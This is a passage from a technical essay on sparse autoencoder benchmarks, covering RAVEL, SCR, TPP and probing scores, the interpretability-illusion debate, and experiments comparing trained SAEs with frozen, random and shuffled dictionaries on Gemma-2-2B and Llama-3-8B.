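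SAEBench leaves the error term out of RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues explain in their appendix that including it lowered the cause score and often reduced the disentanglement score by about 0.02, probably because the error term contains information about Paris that the latents missed, which counteracts the edit. The original RAVEL experiments also decoded without this correction, and Huang and colleagues warned that a large reconstruction loss makes an SAE's results less faithful to the model.

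RAVEL in SAEBench therefore measures both how well the latents separate the attributes and how much of the activation the dictionary preserves. This may help explain why RAVEL scores were best for dictionaries with an L0 above 400, although researchers usually prefer values between 20 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues, who found this surprising, suggest that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one latent. But denser dictionaries also reconstruct activations better, which would raise their isolation scores even if their latents separated the attributes no better.

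It also means that a dictionary can score well below 0.5. Chanin's scrambled and random dictionaries scored about 0.29, which would be hard to explain if an empty mask could always restore the original activation. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, a partly random Llama-3-8B dictionary scored 0.485, which is surprisingly high because it apparently never fired. Without the error term, a dictionary that never fires would replace every city's activation with the same vector, which should lower the isolation score. Perhaps their setup added the error back, or perhaps they edited a layer so late that the model had already moved the relevant facts to other tokens. In either case, the right baseline for a RAVEL score is the score of the same dictionary, in the same setup, with an empty mask.

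### Ablating latents and reading a probe

SAEBench has two more scores that involve changing latents, but they measure the effect on a classifier instead of the model's output. Both are based on SHIFT, which Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). In SHIFT, a person looks through the latents that influence a biased classifier, judges which ones are irrelevant to its task, and switches them off. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Removal Tasks* replaced the person with a language model and added a second test for datasets with many classes. SAEBench selects latents automatically without the language model, to avoid its cost and possible biases.

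Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately misleading dataset. In one case it contains short biographies of male professors and female nurses only. A linear classifier trained to tell the professions apart will learn to rely partly on gender. The test then has three steps:

1. Train another probe to detect gender, and use it to find the latents that contribute most to the gender signal.
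2. Set the top $n$ of those latents to zero.
3. Measure the biased classifier's accuracy on a balanced set, which includes female professors and male nurses.

If the latents for gender are separate from those for profession, removing them should make the classifier better at its real task. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

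The oracle is a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. Suppose the biased classifier gets 60% of the balanced set right, the oracle gets 95%, and the ablation raises the biased classifier to 74%. The score is then 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.40. SAEBench runs this test on four pairs of professions, with gender as the spurious signal, and on four pairs of Amazon product categories, with sentiment as the spurious signal.

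Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) needs no misleading dataset. It takes several classes of the same kind, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, and trains one probe per class on the model's activations. For each class $i$, it ablates the latents that contribute most to that class and measures the accuracy of all the probes. With $A_j$ for the accuracy of probe $j$ before ablation and $A_{i,j}$ for its accuracy after ablating the latents of class $i$, the score is

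$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If ablating the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average, the contribution to the score is 0.13. Karvonen and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign, but their reported scores are positive when ablation lowers the targeted probe's accuracy more than the others'.

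Both tests add the reconstruction error back, and both scores are differences, so an ablation that does nothing scores 0. The probes are also linear, which makes the effect of an ablation easy to calculate. If a probe has weights $w$, setting a group of latents $L$ to zero changes its output by

$$-\sum_{i \in L} z_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

A latent therefore matters if it fires and its decoder vector points along the probe's direction. SCR, TPP and RAVEL all depend on the decoder, which sparse probing does not use.

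Karvonen and colleagues argue that setting latents to zero is a stricter test than swapping them. If a model spreads a concept over twenty latents, changing a few of the strongest might change its answer, but removing the concept requires finding nearly all of them. SCR and TPP can therefore detect an incomplete set of latents that would pass RAVEL.

Neither SCR nor TPP shows how the language model behaves. SAEBench computes both scores from stored activations and never runs the model on the edited ones. The ablation changes the output of a classifier that the researchers trained, and the model itself might use gender or profession in some other way, or ignore them. In this respect, both tests are closer to sparse probing than their use of ablation suggests. Chanin also found that both are unreliable measures of dictionary quality.

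### How much of the score belongs to the search

Interventions are stronger evidence than probes for claims about what a model uses, and researchers often treat them as stronger evidence in general. But a high RAVEL score is not necessarily stronger evidence about the dictionary, because the score depends on both the dictionary and the mask, and training fits the mask to labelled examples of exactly the behaviour that the test measures.

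A mask over 65,000 latents has 65,000 adjustable parameters, about nine per training example, while a probe on five latents has only six. Most of the mask's parameters have no effect on a given pair of cities, because swapping a latent that is inactive for both changes nothing. With an L0 of 100, at most 200 latents can matter for any one pair, but that still leaves training a very large number of possible edits to choose from.

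Huang and colleagues' results show how much the selection method can affect the score. Ordinary neurons, selected by a mask trained on the edits, scored 0.522 on new entities, while SAE latents, selected by a classifier, scored 0.486. The neurons were selected by optimizing for the test itself, so their higher score doesn't show that they separate attributes better than latents do. SAEBench avoids this problem when it compares SAEs with each other, because it trains the same kind of mask for every dictionary. But the absolute score still includes whatever the mask training could have achieved with any large collection of directions.

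Held-out examples protect against some of this, depending on what is held out. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read attributes of cities from Llama2-7B's activations. Accuracy was essentially 100% for every attribute when the test used familiar cities in new sentences, but fell to 78% for country and 18% for latitude when the cities were new. A classifier that had only memorised where each city lies would score perfectly on the easier test. Karvonen and colleagues specify that SAEBench's test examples are separate from its training examples, but not that they involve different cities.

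The control from sparse probing also applies to causal editing. Researchers can train the same kind of mask on a random dictionary and compare the scores, as Korznikov and colleagues did with their partly random dictionaries.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an edit along a direction can change a model's behaviour in the intended way even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. They called this an "interpretability illusion". Even an edit that works every time on new examples may therefore not show that the model normally uses the direction.

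Their toy network takes a number $x$ and computes three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$. Its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which always equals $x$. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first unit is "disconnected" because it varies with the input but is not connected to the output. The second is "dormant" because it is connected to the output but is always zero.

Now run the network on $x = 1$, which gives $h = (1, 0, 1)$, and patch in information from $x' = 5$, which gives $(5, 0, 5)$. The patch applies only to the direction halfway between the first two units. Along that direction, the original activation has the component $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and the source has $(2.5, 2.5, 0)$. Replacing one with the other gives

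$$(1,0,1) - (0.5,0.5,0) + (2.5,2.5,0) = (3,2,1)$$

and an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The edit succeeds completely, and it would succeed for any pair of inputs. Yet patching either of the first two units alone has no effect. The edit works because the disconnected unit carries information about the input, and the combined direction leaks that information into the dormant unit, which passes it to the output. It creates a pathway that the network never uses on its own inputs.

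Makelov and colleagues reported real cases of this in GPT-2 Small, including in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object. DAS found a direction inside a feed-forward layer that changed the answer, but most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. They also described a successful case in the same task, at a location where earlier work had already identified the relevant computation. They recommended using knowledge of this kind about the model to check the results of a search.

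Wu, Geiger and colleagues, four of whom also worked on RAVEL, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations can also satisfy it. A test based on that definition can therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves would accept. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credited the examples with moving the field forward.

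The two sides agree on the toy calculation, which is enough to show that a perfect cause score on new inputs doesn't prove the model normally uses the edited direction. An isolation score doesn't prove it either, since an edit can work through a route the model doesn't normally use and still leave other attributes unchanged. Interchange interventions can have the same problem. Although each swapped value comes from a real input, the mixture of Tokyo and Paris values may be a state that the model never reaches by itself, just as $(3, 2, 1)$ is for the toy network.

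It is uncertain how often this affects SAEs. SAEBench's dictionaries come from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The disputed direction was inside a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, which maps 3,072 values to 768 and so must ignore at least three quarters of the 3,072 dimensions. The residual stream has no equally obvious source of disconnected directions.

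Training may also give an SAE some protection. If activations never vary along a dormant direction, any component of a decoder vector in that direction makes the reconstruction worse, so training should shrink it. A decoder vector fixed at random values will have a component in almost every direction, including dormant ones. A mask trained on such vectors could in principle find edits that work artificially, through the dormant directions. A high cause score is therefore harder to interpret for a random decoder than for a trained one.

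## Experiments that hold part of the dictionary at random values

Korznikov and colleagues ran the control recommended in the last two sections. In February 2026 they published benchmark results for SAEs in which some of the weights stayed at or near their random starting values, and they later revised the paper. In the summary of both versions, they write that these baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The figures are accurate, but the 0.69 for probing and the 0.73 for editing come from different baselines, both of which had a fully trained encoder.

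### What stayed random and what learned

Each baseline is an ordinary SAE with one restriction on its training:

- In the frozen decoder, every decoder vector keeps its random starting direction. The encoder trains freely, so it learns when to add each random vector to the reconstruction.
- In the frozen encoder, every encoder vector keeps its random starting direction, which largely settles in advance which tokens make a latent fire. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.
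- In the soft-frozen decoder, the decoder vectors can move, but only while their cosine similarity with their starting direction is at least 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The encoder trains freely.

The experiments used layers 12 and 19 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B, and layer 16 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Each SAE trained on 500 million tokens of web text, which took about 12 hours on one GPU. The trained SAEs and the baselines used the same data order and hyperparameters. Korznikov and colleagues focused on BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs and trained them at L0 values of 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320. The most detailed results are for an L0 of 160, with three random seeds for each SAE.

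Korznikov and colleagues also compared two ways of drawing the random vectors. An isotropic start draws directions uniformly. A covariance start draws from a normal distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so its vectors tend to lie along directions in which the activations vary a lot. These vectors are random but already contain some information about the model. For their main figures, they used whichever start worked best for each baseline, which was covariance for the frozen decoder and isotropic for the other two.

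### The headline pairs

These are the mean scores for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, $k=1$ | Probing, $k=5$ | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder (covariance start) | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder (isotropic start) | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
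| Soft-frozen decoder (isotropic start) | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but falls 0.166 below the trained SAE on editing. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but falls below the trained SAE on probing, by 0.062 with one latent and 0.126 with five. The frozen encoder scores lower than the trained SAE on both tests, so no baseline in this table matches the trained SAE on both.

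The mixture probably arises because each results table in the paper ends with the gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline, which is chosen separately for every metric. This comparison is reasonable if the question is whether an SAE can reach a given score without full training, since one example is enough to show that it can. But it favours the baselines somewhat, because the highest of five noisy scores is likely to be inflated by chance. It also can't show that any one baseline is as good as a trained SAE overall.

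The JumpReLU results on the same layer support the paper's case better. With a frozen decoder and an isotropic start, JumpReLU scored 0.702 on probing at $k=1$, against 0.704 for the trained SAE, but only 0.591 on editing, against 0.722. With a soft-frozen decoder, it scored 0.672 on probing and 0.739 on editing, both fairly close to the trained SAE's scores.

The interpretability result also relies mostly on the soft-frozen decoder. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions for 200 randomly chosen latents per SAE and tested each one on 100 new passages, half of which made the latent fire. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.88 in the text of the first version (0.87 in the abstract), compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. The frozen encoder scored much lower, with roughly 30% of its latents above 0.7. Still, some latents in both baselines had sensible descriptions, such as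 names of sports teams or words expressing kindness, which is surprising for latents with random encoder vectors.

### Other layers and larger $k$

The results for BatchTopK on the other two layers, again at an L0 of 160 and with the same starts, look different:

| Layer | Test | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | Probing, $k=1$ | 0.806 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.758 |
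| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | Editing | 0.512 | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.509 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | Probing, $k=1$ | 0.766 | 0.689 | 0.713 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | Editing | 0.533 | 0.491 | 0.492 | 0.519 |

Training improved probing more on Gemma's layer 19 than on layer 12. On layer 19, the best baseline scored 0.048 below the fully trained dictionary for BatchTopK and 0.077 below it for JumpReLU. The first version of the paper reports gaps of 0.001 to 0.07 at $k=1$, but its tables include larger ones, such as the frozen encoder's gaps of 0.083 for BatchTopK on layer 12 and 0.112 for JumpReLU on layer 19.

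Editing scores on these two layers are nearly useless for comparing dictionaries, because they all lie between 0.48 and 0.54, whether or not the dictionary was trained. An SAE trained without any restriction scores barely higher than one with random weights, but it also scores barely higher than an edit that changes nothing. The evidence that random baselines can match trained SAEs on editing therefore comes from one layer of one model.

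Keeping five latents instead of one widened the probing gap in five of the six combinations of design and layer. The change was largest for JumpReLU on Gemma's layer 12, where the gap to the best baseline grew from 0.002 to 0.053. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that trained dictionaries are better at spreading complementary information over several latents, which a test with one latent can't detect.

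### What the significance tests say

The revised paper adds t-tests. Counting the two initializations of the frozen decoder and of the frozen encoder separately, there are five baselines for each design and layer, which gives 30 comparisons per benchmark. Trained dictionaries scored significantly higher in 21 of the 30 probing comparisons and 20 of the 30 editing comparisons. The other 19 of 60 showed no significant difference, which is nearly a third, although the paper calls it roughly a quarter. The probing tests apparently cover only $k=1$, since the Llama results at $k=5$ have no significance marks, even where the scores compared are 0.882 and 0.500.

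It matters which comparisons fell short. A one-sided Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, reproduces both totals from the published means and standard deviations:

| Baseline | Probing: trained significantly higher | Editing: trained significantly higher |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Frozen encoder | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

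Fully freezing either the encoder or the decoder significantly lowered the editing score in all but four cases. All four were for JumpReLU on Gemma's layer 19, where the trained SAE scored only 0.511. The statistical evidence that baselines match trained SAEs on editing therefore comes almost entirely from the soft-frozen decoder.

A non-significant gap is weak evidence that two scores are equal, especially with three seeds. The headline probing scores, 0.721 and 0.692, had standard deviations across runs of 0.026 and 0.014, so a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.02 to 0.08. These results are compatible both with training the decoder making no difference to the score and with it adding 0.08. A gain of 0.08 would be slightly more than this trained SAE's whole lead over the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues reported for single numbers in Gemma-2-2B's raw activations. With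 this much variation, an observed gap below about 0.04 could not have reached significance.

To support a claim of equality, the researchers would need to say in advance how small a gap they would ignore, then run enough seeds to show that the true gap is smaller. Their comparisons instead suggest that training makes a difference. At $k=1$, the trained SAE had the higher mean in all 30 probing comparisons, including the nine that were not significant. The 30 are not independent, because five baselines share each trained SAE, but if training made no difference, one would expect at least a few to favor the baseline. On editing, the trained SAE was ahead in 28 of 30 comparisons, and both exceptions were soft-frozen decoders on Gemma's layer 12.

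At $k=5$ the headline probing pair becomes 0.849 and 0.797. The same one-sided test finds that difference significant.

### Probing a trained encoder

The main problem with the headline probing result is that sparse probing never uses the decoder, as Chanin confirmed by shuffling one. A frozen-decoder SAE still has an encoder trained on 500 million tokens, so the probe is testing trained latents.

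The 0.69 therefore shows that an encoder can learn to separate labelled concepts almost as well with a random decoder as with a trained one. This is a result about SAE training, not evidence that random latents do well on probing.

The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline for that question. It scored 0.638, compared with 0.500 for guessing and 0.721 for the trained SAE. So random encoder directions were enough to get about 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and the other 38% required training. This is a serious problem for anyone who reports a probing accuracy of 0.72 without a baseline. But the frozen encoder also did about as well as Karvonen and colleagues' raw-activation baseline, so searching 73,728 random directions was roughly as good as searching the model's own 2,304 activation values.

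Korznikov and colleagues attribute their probing results to the large number of latents, since some of the tens of thousands will correlate with a concept by chance. This could explain the frozen encoder's score, but it doesn't explain the frozen decoder's higher score, because with a frozen decoder the encoder could still learn the correlation.

A baseline that reconstructs activations poorly can still score higher on probing than one that reconstructs them much better. On Gemma's layer 12, the JumpReLU frozen encoder with a covariance start had an explained variance of −0.017, slightly worse than guessing the mean. Its probing accuracy was 0.652, higher than that of the isotropic frozen encoder, whose explained variance was 0.609. Editing, unlike probing, uses the decoder, and on that test the covariance-start encoder scored only 0.423.

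### How far a soft-frozen vector can move

The editing result depends on how random the soft-frozen decoder really is. A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to the start, but it allows a turn of 37 degrees, which moves the tip of a vector by 63% of its length. Suppose that $r$ is a latent's random starting direction and $f$ is a direction that the model uses, perpendicular to $r$, both of length 1. If $\tau$ is the lowest similarity allowed, the vector can turn as far as

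$$d = \tau\,r + \sqrt{1-\tau^2}\,f, \qquad \cos(d, f) = \sqrt{1-\tau^2}$$

With $\tau = 0.8$, it can start at zero similarity with $f$ and reach 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02, so 0.6 is almost 30 times the typical chance value. Tighter limits lower the maximum to 0.44 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.31 at $\tau = 0.95$, which is still 15 times the chance value.

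A similarity of 0.6 could be plenty for causal editing. If an edit raises this latent's value by 10, the activation moves by 6 along $f$ and by 8 along $r$. Because $r$ is random, the movement of 8 shifts the activation by only about 0.17 along any other direction the model uses. The trained mask can also swap several latents at once. If nine latents with the same similarity to $f$ each rise by 10, their movements along $f$ add up to 54, while their random parts partly cancel and come to about 24. This edit causes more unrelated movement than one with a single vector along $f$, but it might well change the intended answer and leave the others alone.

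The paper's ablation compares a frozen decoder with a soft-frozen one. Both start with isotropic vectors, and the only difference is that the soft-frozen decoder's vectors can turn by up to 37 degrees during training. For BatchTopK on Gemma's layer 12, letting the vectors turn raised explained variance from 0.430 to 0.785 and the editing score from 0.562 to 0.728, slightly above the fully trained SAE's 0.720. It therefore seems more accurate to call the soft-frozen decoder a trained SAE with a restricted decoder than a random baseline.

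Korznikov and colleagues interpret the results differently, as lazy training. They see much of what looks like feature discovery as the efficient use of nearly fixed random vectors, with tiny adjustments to the encoder and decoder. After 5% of its training steps, a JumpReLU SAE with no restrictions had reached an explained variance of 0.80, against a final 0.86, while most of its decoder vectors had hardly turned. After 10%, explained variance was 0.82 and the vectors' similarities to their starting directions were still concentrated near 0.8, so they set the limit at 0.8. They also calculate that a vector held this close to its start has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with any particular true feature. They take the ablation as further confirmation, since the baselines stayed competitive across both models and all three layers.

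If vectors in ordinary SAEs also turn by only about 37 degrees, the soft-frozen decoder is a fair picture of normal training, and it is informative that mostly random vectors do well on the usual scores. But the histograms of decoder similarity cover only the first tenth of training. Also, the calculation concerns similarities of 0.8, while the editing example above works at 0.6. Whether a vector with a similarity of 0.6 has "learned" a feature is partly a matter of definition. In the synthetic experiment, a feature counted as recovered only above 0.8, so this vector would not qualify. A lower threshold may be enough for an edit that needs to change one fact.

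The probing scores are also evidence against the lazy-training account. If the soft-frozen decoder captured nearly everything that training does, it should probe about as well as the trained SAE, but at $k=5$ it scored 0.723 against 0.849. Even the completely frozen decoder with the same isotropic start scored higher, at 0.768, despite much worse reconstruction. The reason isn't obvious, but when the decoder vectors can adjust slightly, the encoder may spread each concept over more latents, which would improve reconstruction but hurt a probe limited to five latents.

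### A dictionary that never fires

The Llama dictionary that apparently never fired but scored 0.485 on editing was the JumpReLU frozen decoder with a covariance start. Its explained variance and probing accuracy both had a standard deviation of 0.000 across copies, so all the copies must have collapsed in the same way.

This failure provides a rough measurement of the RAVEL floor for one layer. Taking 0.485 as the score for doing nothing changes how the other JumpReLU dictionaries on Llama look:

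| Dictionary | Editing score | Share of trained score | Margin over 0.485 | Share of trained margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.527 | 100% | 0.042 | 100% |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.521 | 99% | 0.036 | 86% |
| Frozen encoder (isotropic start) | 0.498 | 94% | 0.013 | 31% |
| Frozen decoder (isotropic start) | 0.485 | 92% | 0.000 | 0% |

The isotropic frozen decoder did not collapse, as it had an explained variance of 0.291 and a probing accuracy of 0.685, but its editing score was the same as that of the SAE that did nothing. That score is 92% of the trained SAE's, even though the random decoder retains none of the trained SAE's editing ability on this measure. The margins are small and the trained score has a standard deviation of 0.012, so the percentages in the last column are very rough. They still favour the paper's argument in the case of the soft-frozen decoder, which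 kept most of the trained SAE's small margin over the SAE that did nothing.

The collapsed SAE also accounts for one of the 21 significant probing results in favour of training and one of the 20 significant editing results. Removing it would hardly change the totals, but a dictionary that never fires is easy for a trained SAE to beat.

On Gemma's layer 12, the covariance frozen encoders scored only 0.400 and 0.423, probably because their poor reconstructions damaged answers that the edit was supposed to preserve. The floor there can't be 0.5, and it may differ between dictionaries, so the frozen decoder's 0.554 could include a fair number of successful edits or very few.

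### From a verdict on SAEs to a verdict on metrics

The two versions of the paper give the same headline numbers but draw different conclusions. The first version's abstract ended by claiming that SAEs in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". Korznikov and colleagues were blunter in a summary they posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, where they called SAEs "barely better than random baselines". The revised abstract concludes that current metrics "are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features" and offers the baselines as a protocol for future evaluations.

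The experiments support the revised conclusion much better than the earlier one. If an SAE with a random encoder reaches most of a trained SAE's probing accuracy, that accuracy alone can't validate the trained SAE. The earlier conclusion also assumes that the benchmarks would have detected a good decomposition if there were one, and the paper gives reasons to doubt this. The closing paragraph of the first version already said that the paper was not intended as a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm, so the revision partly brings the abstract into line with the rest of the paper.

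The revised paper still uses the word "match", which reasonably describes the soft-frozen decoder's editing scores. The word fits the probing results poorly, because trained dictionaries did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons in the paper.

The revised paper recommends four steps for anyone who claims that a new SAE design has learned meaningful features because it scores well:

1. Train all three baselines alongside the new SAE, with the same data and hyperparameters, using a covariance start for the frozen decoder and an isotropic start for the other two.
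2. Run the new SAE and the baselines on every metric that the claim relies on.
3. Use several seeds where feasible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Read the gaps metric by metric, without reducing them to a single pass or fail.

This takes little compute by the standards of the field. At about 12 hours per run, three baselines with three seeds each would take four or five days on a single GPU. The fourth step is particularly sensible because the gaps differ so much between metrics. Researchers would still have to decide how large a gap is enough and which baseline is relevant to each metric. For probing, the relevant baseline is the frozen encoder, and beating only the frozen decoder is little evidence about a new SAE's latents. For editing, measuring an empty-mask score for every dictionary would be a useful fifth step.

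ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists Korznikov and colleagues' paper on its website for 2026 with the revised abstract, but does not specify whether it belongs to the main conference or a workshop. The revised manuscript includes the checklist that NeurIPS, another such conference, requires from submissions. The code is public, but there appears to be no published reply or independent replication, so the results rest on one group's training runs.

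## Experiments with fully random and scrambled dictionaries

In each of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines, at least one half of the SAE learned normally. In May 2026, Chanin tested a dictionary in which neither half was trained, and another that kept both trained halves but mismatched them. The fully random dictionary still did fairly well on sparse probing. On causal editing, both dictionaries scored about 0.29, against 0.70 for the trained SAE. These results are compatible with Korznikov and colleagues' finding that random baselines can match trained SAEs on editing, once reconstruction quality is taken into account.

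### Two ways to break a dictionary

Both broken dictionaries start from the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. This SAE uses JumpReLU and has an average of 124.7 active latents per token.

The random dictionary has random weights in place of the trained ones. Its sparsity would normally be arbitrary, making the comparison unfair, so Chanin gave all its latents a single threshold and tuned it on 20,000 tokens until L0 was 124.5. The trained SAE has a learned threshold for each latent, ranging from 2.59 to 16.76.

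The shuffled dictionary keeps the trained encoder but reassigns the decoder vectors among the latents. A latent that fires on places in France still fires on them, but it might now add the vector that used to belong to a latent for Python code.

Chanin ran every test three times with different evaluation seeds. To save compute, he used three of the default probing datasets (biographies, Amazon reviews and news) and smaller versions of some other tests. The ± figures are the spread over the three runs.

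| Test | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, default, $k=5$ | 0.858 ± 0.004 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.744 ± 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.745 ± 0.003 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 ± 0.010 | 0.790 ± 0.005 | 0.694 ± 0.012 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 ± 0.004 | 0.290 ± 0.002 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |
| SCR, top 10 latents | 0.208 ± 0.025 | −0.002 ± 0.039 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |
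| TPP, top 10 latents | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |

The two probing tests and automated interpretability depend only on when latents fire, which shuffling the decoder doesn't change. RAVEL, SCR and TPP also depend on what the latents add to the activation, and on these tests the shuffled dictionary does about as badly as the random one.

### How much of the probing score is left

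On the default probing test, the random dictionary covers most of the distance from coin-flip accuracy to the trained score:

$$\frac{0.744 - 0.5}{0.858 - 0.5} \approx 0.68$$

The same calculation for sae-probes gives 0.245 / 0.381, or about 64%. So random directions in the same activations can reproduce roughly two thirds of the trained SAE's apparent achievement. As Chanin points out, someone who saw only the 0.744 might mistake the random dictionary for a weak but meaningful SAE.

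Training still made a clear difference, since the remaining gap of 0.114 on the default test is many times larger than the spread between runs. This gap is much smaller than the 0.358 lead over a coin flip, but it is more relevant for judging what the dictionary learned.

The 64% is less certain than the 68%. If some sae-probes tasks have unequal classes, always guessing the larger class would score above 0.5, and the random dictionary's share would be lower. With a floor of 0.6, for example, it would be 52%. The trained SAE also scores 0.075 higher on sae-probes here than the 0.806 in Chanin's full runs. He doesn't list sae-probes among the tests he reduced, but the most likely explanation seems to be that he used fewer tasks here. The random dictionary's share could be different on the full set of 113.

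Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder is a good check on these numbers because random directions also determine when it fires. At $k=5$ on the same layer, its score is 66% of the way from 0.5 to the trained score for BatchTopK and 72% for JumpReLU. The two studies therefore agree closely on probing, despite different dictionary sizes and somewhat different tasks. The agreement also suggests that Chanin's single threshold did little harm, since the frozen encoder's thresholds were learned.

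In Korznikov and colleagues' results, five latents from the isotropic frozen encoder averaged 0.775 over the six combinations of design and layer, while one latent from the trained SAE averaged 0.768. On these tasks, training the SAE raised the score about as much as letting the probe use five latents from the frozen encoder instead of one.

For its interpretability score, SAEBench tests each description on 14 passages, ten chosen at random and four that make the latent fire. If none of the random passages makes it fire, a judge that always answered "no" would score 10/14, or 0.71, so the random dictionary's 0.694 is about what a judge could get without reading the description. Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, so the same judge would score 0.50 on their test, and the two sets of interpretability scores aren't comparable.

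### Why editing falls to 0.29

The broken dictionaries' RAVEL score of 0.29 is well below the score of about 0.5 that an edit gets by leaving the model unchanged. Scores can fall this low because SAEBench's version of RAVEL doesn't add the reconstruction error back, so the model is left with whatever the decoder produces. A trained SAE produces a decent copy of the activation, but the shuffled one adds up vectors for irrelevant things such as Python code.

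A rough calculation shows how bad this copy is. Suppose the trained SAE reconstructs the activation well, so that $x - b_{\text{dec}} \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$, and that the decoder vectors have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Shuffling replaces each $d_i$ with some other vector $d_{\pi(i)}$. The new sum has about the same length as the old one but points in an unrelated direction, so

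$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 \approx \lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2 + \Big\lVert \sum_i z_i d_{\pi(i)} \Big\rVert^2 \approx 2\,\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2$$

If $b_{\text{dec}}$ is close to the average activation, the explained variance is about −1, which means the squared error is about twice what one would get by replacing every activation with the mean. Real decoder vectors overlap more than this estimate assumes, so the true figure could be quite different, but the reconstruction is certainly poor.

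Training a mask can't repair the damage, because the mask only chooses between the Paris value and the Tokyo value for each latent, and both values multiply the wrong vector.

In Chanin's full runs, the intact SAE has a cause score of 0.655 and an isolation score of 0.736. For the broken dictionaries, he reports only the average of the two scores, about 0.29, so they must add up to about 0.58. If no edits succeeded, the model still answered about 58% of the other questions correctly with noise in place of the entity's activation. This is plausible because the edit affects only the last token of a name, which leaves "Marie" in "Marie Curie" intact, and because the model can guess some answers, such as the gender of a Nobel prize winner. Both broken dictionaries scored almost exactly the same, which suggests that 0.29 is the score for destroying the entity's activation at this layer.

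Trained dictionaries score 0.697 and random ones 0.291, a gap of 0.406. A dictionary could close about half of that gap, reaching about 0.5, just by returning the activation intact, without any successful edits. Only the other half has to come from editing.

SCR is useful here because it adds the reconstruction error back, so poor reconstruction can't lower the score. The trained SAE scored 0.208 and both broken ones scored about zero. In the broken dictionaries, setting ten latents to zero removed vectors that had little to do with the spurious signal, so the biased classifier stayed biased. The trained decoder vectors therefore contain something the broken dictionaries lack, although SCR has its own reliability problems. The TPP result is weaker. The trained SAE scored only 0.046, with a spread of 0.029, and three runs are too few to be confident of a gap that small, although Chanin counts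 the result as a clear failure for both broken dictionaries.

### Why partly trained dictionaries do better

When one half of an SAE is random and the other half is trained, the trained half can compensate. Such an SAE reconstructs activations less well than a normal one, but usually far better than an untrained dictionary.

The next table compares JumpReLU dictionaries from both studies, all on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The studies use different dictionary sizes, L0 values and sets of probing tasks, so small gaps between their results don't mean much.

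| Study | Encoder | Decoder | Explained variance | Probing, $k=5$ | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Trained | Trained | 0.852 | 0.843 | 0.722 |
| | Trained | Within 37° of random start | 0.789 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| | Random (isotropic) | Trained | 0.609 | 0.747 | 0.623 |
| | Trained | Random (isotropic) | 0.457 | 0.771 | 0.591 |
| | Random (covariance) | Trained | −0.017 | 0.720 | 0.423 |
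| Chanin | Trained | Trained | Not reported | 0.858 | 0.697 |
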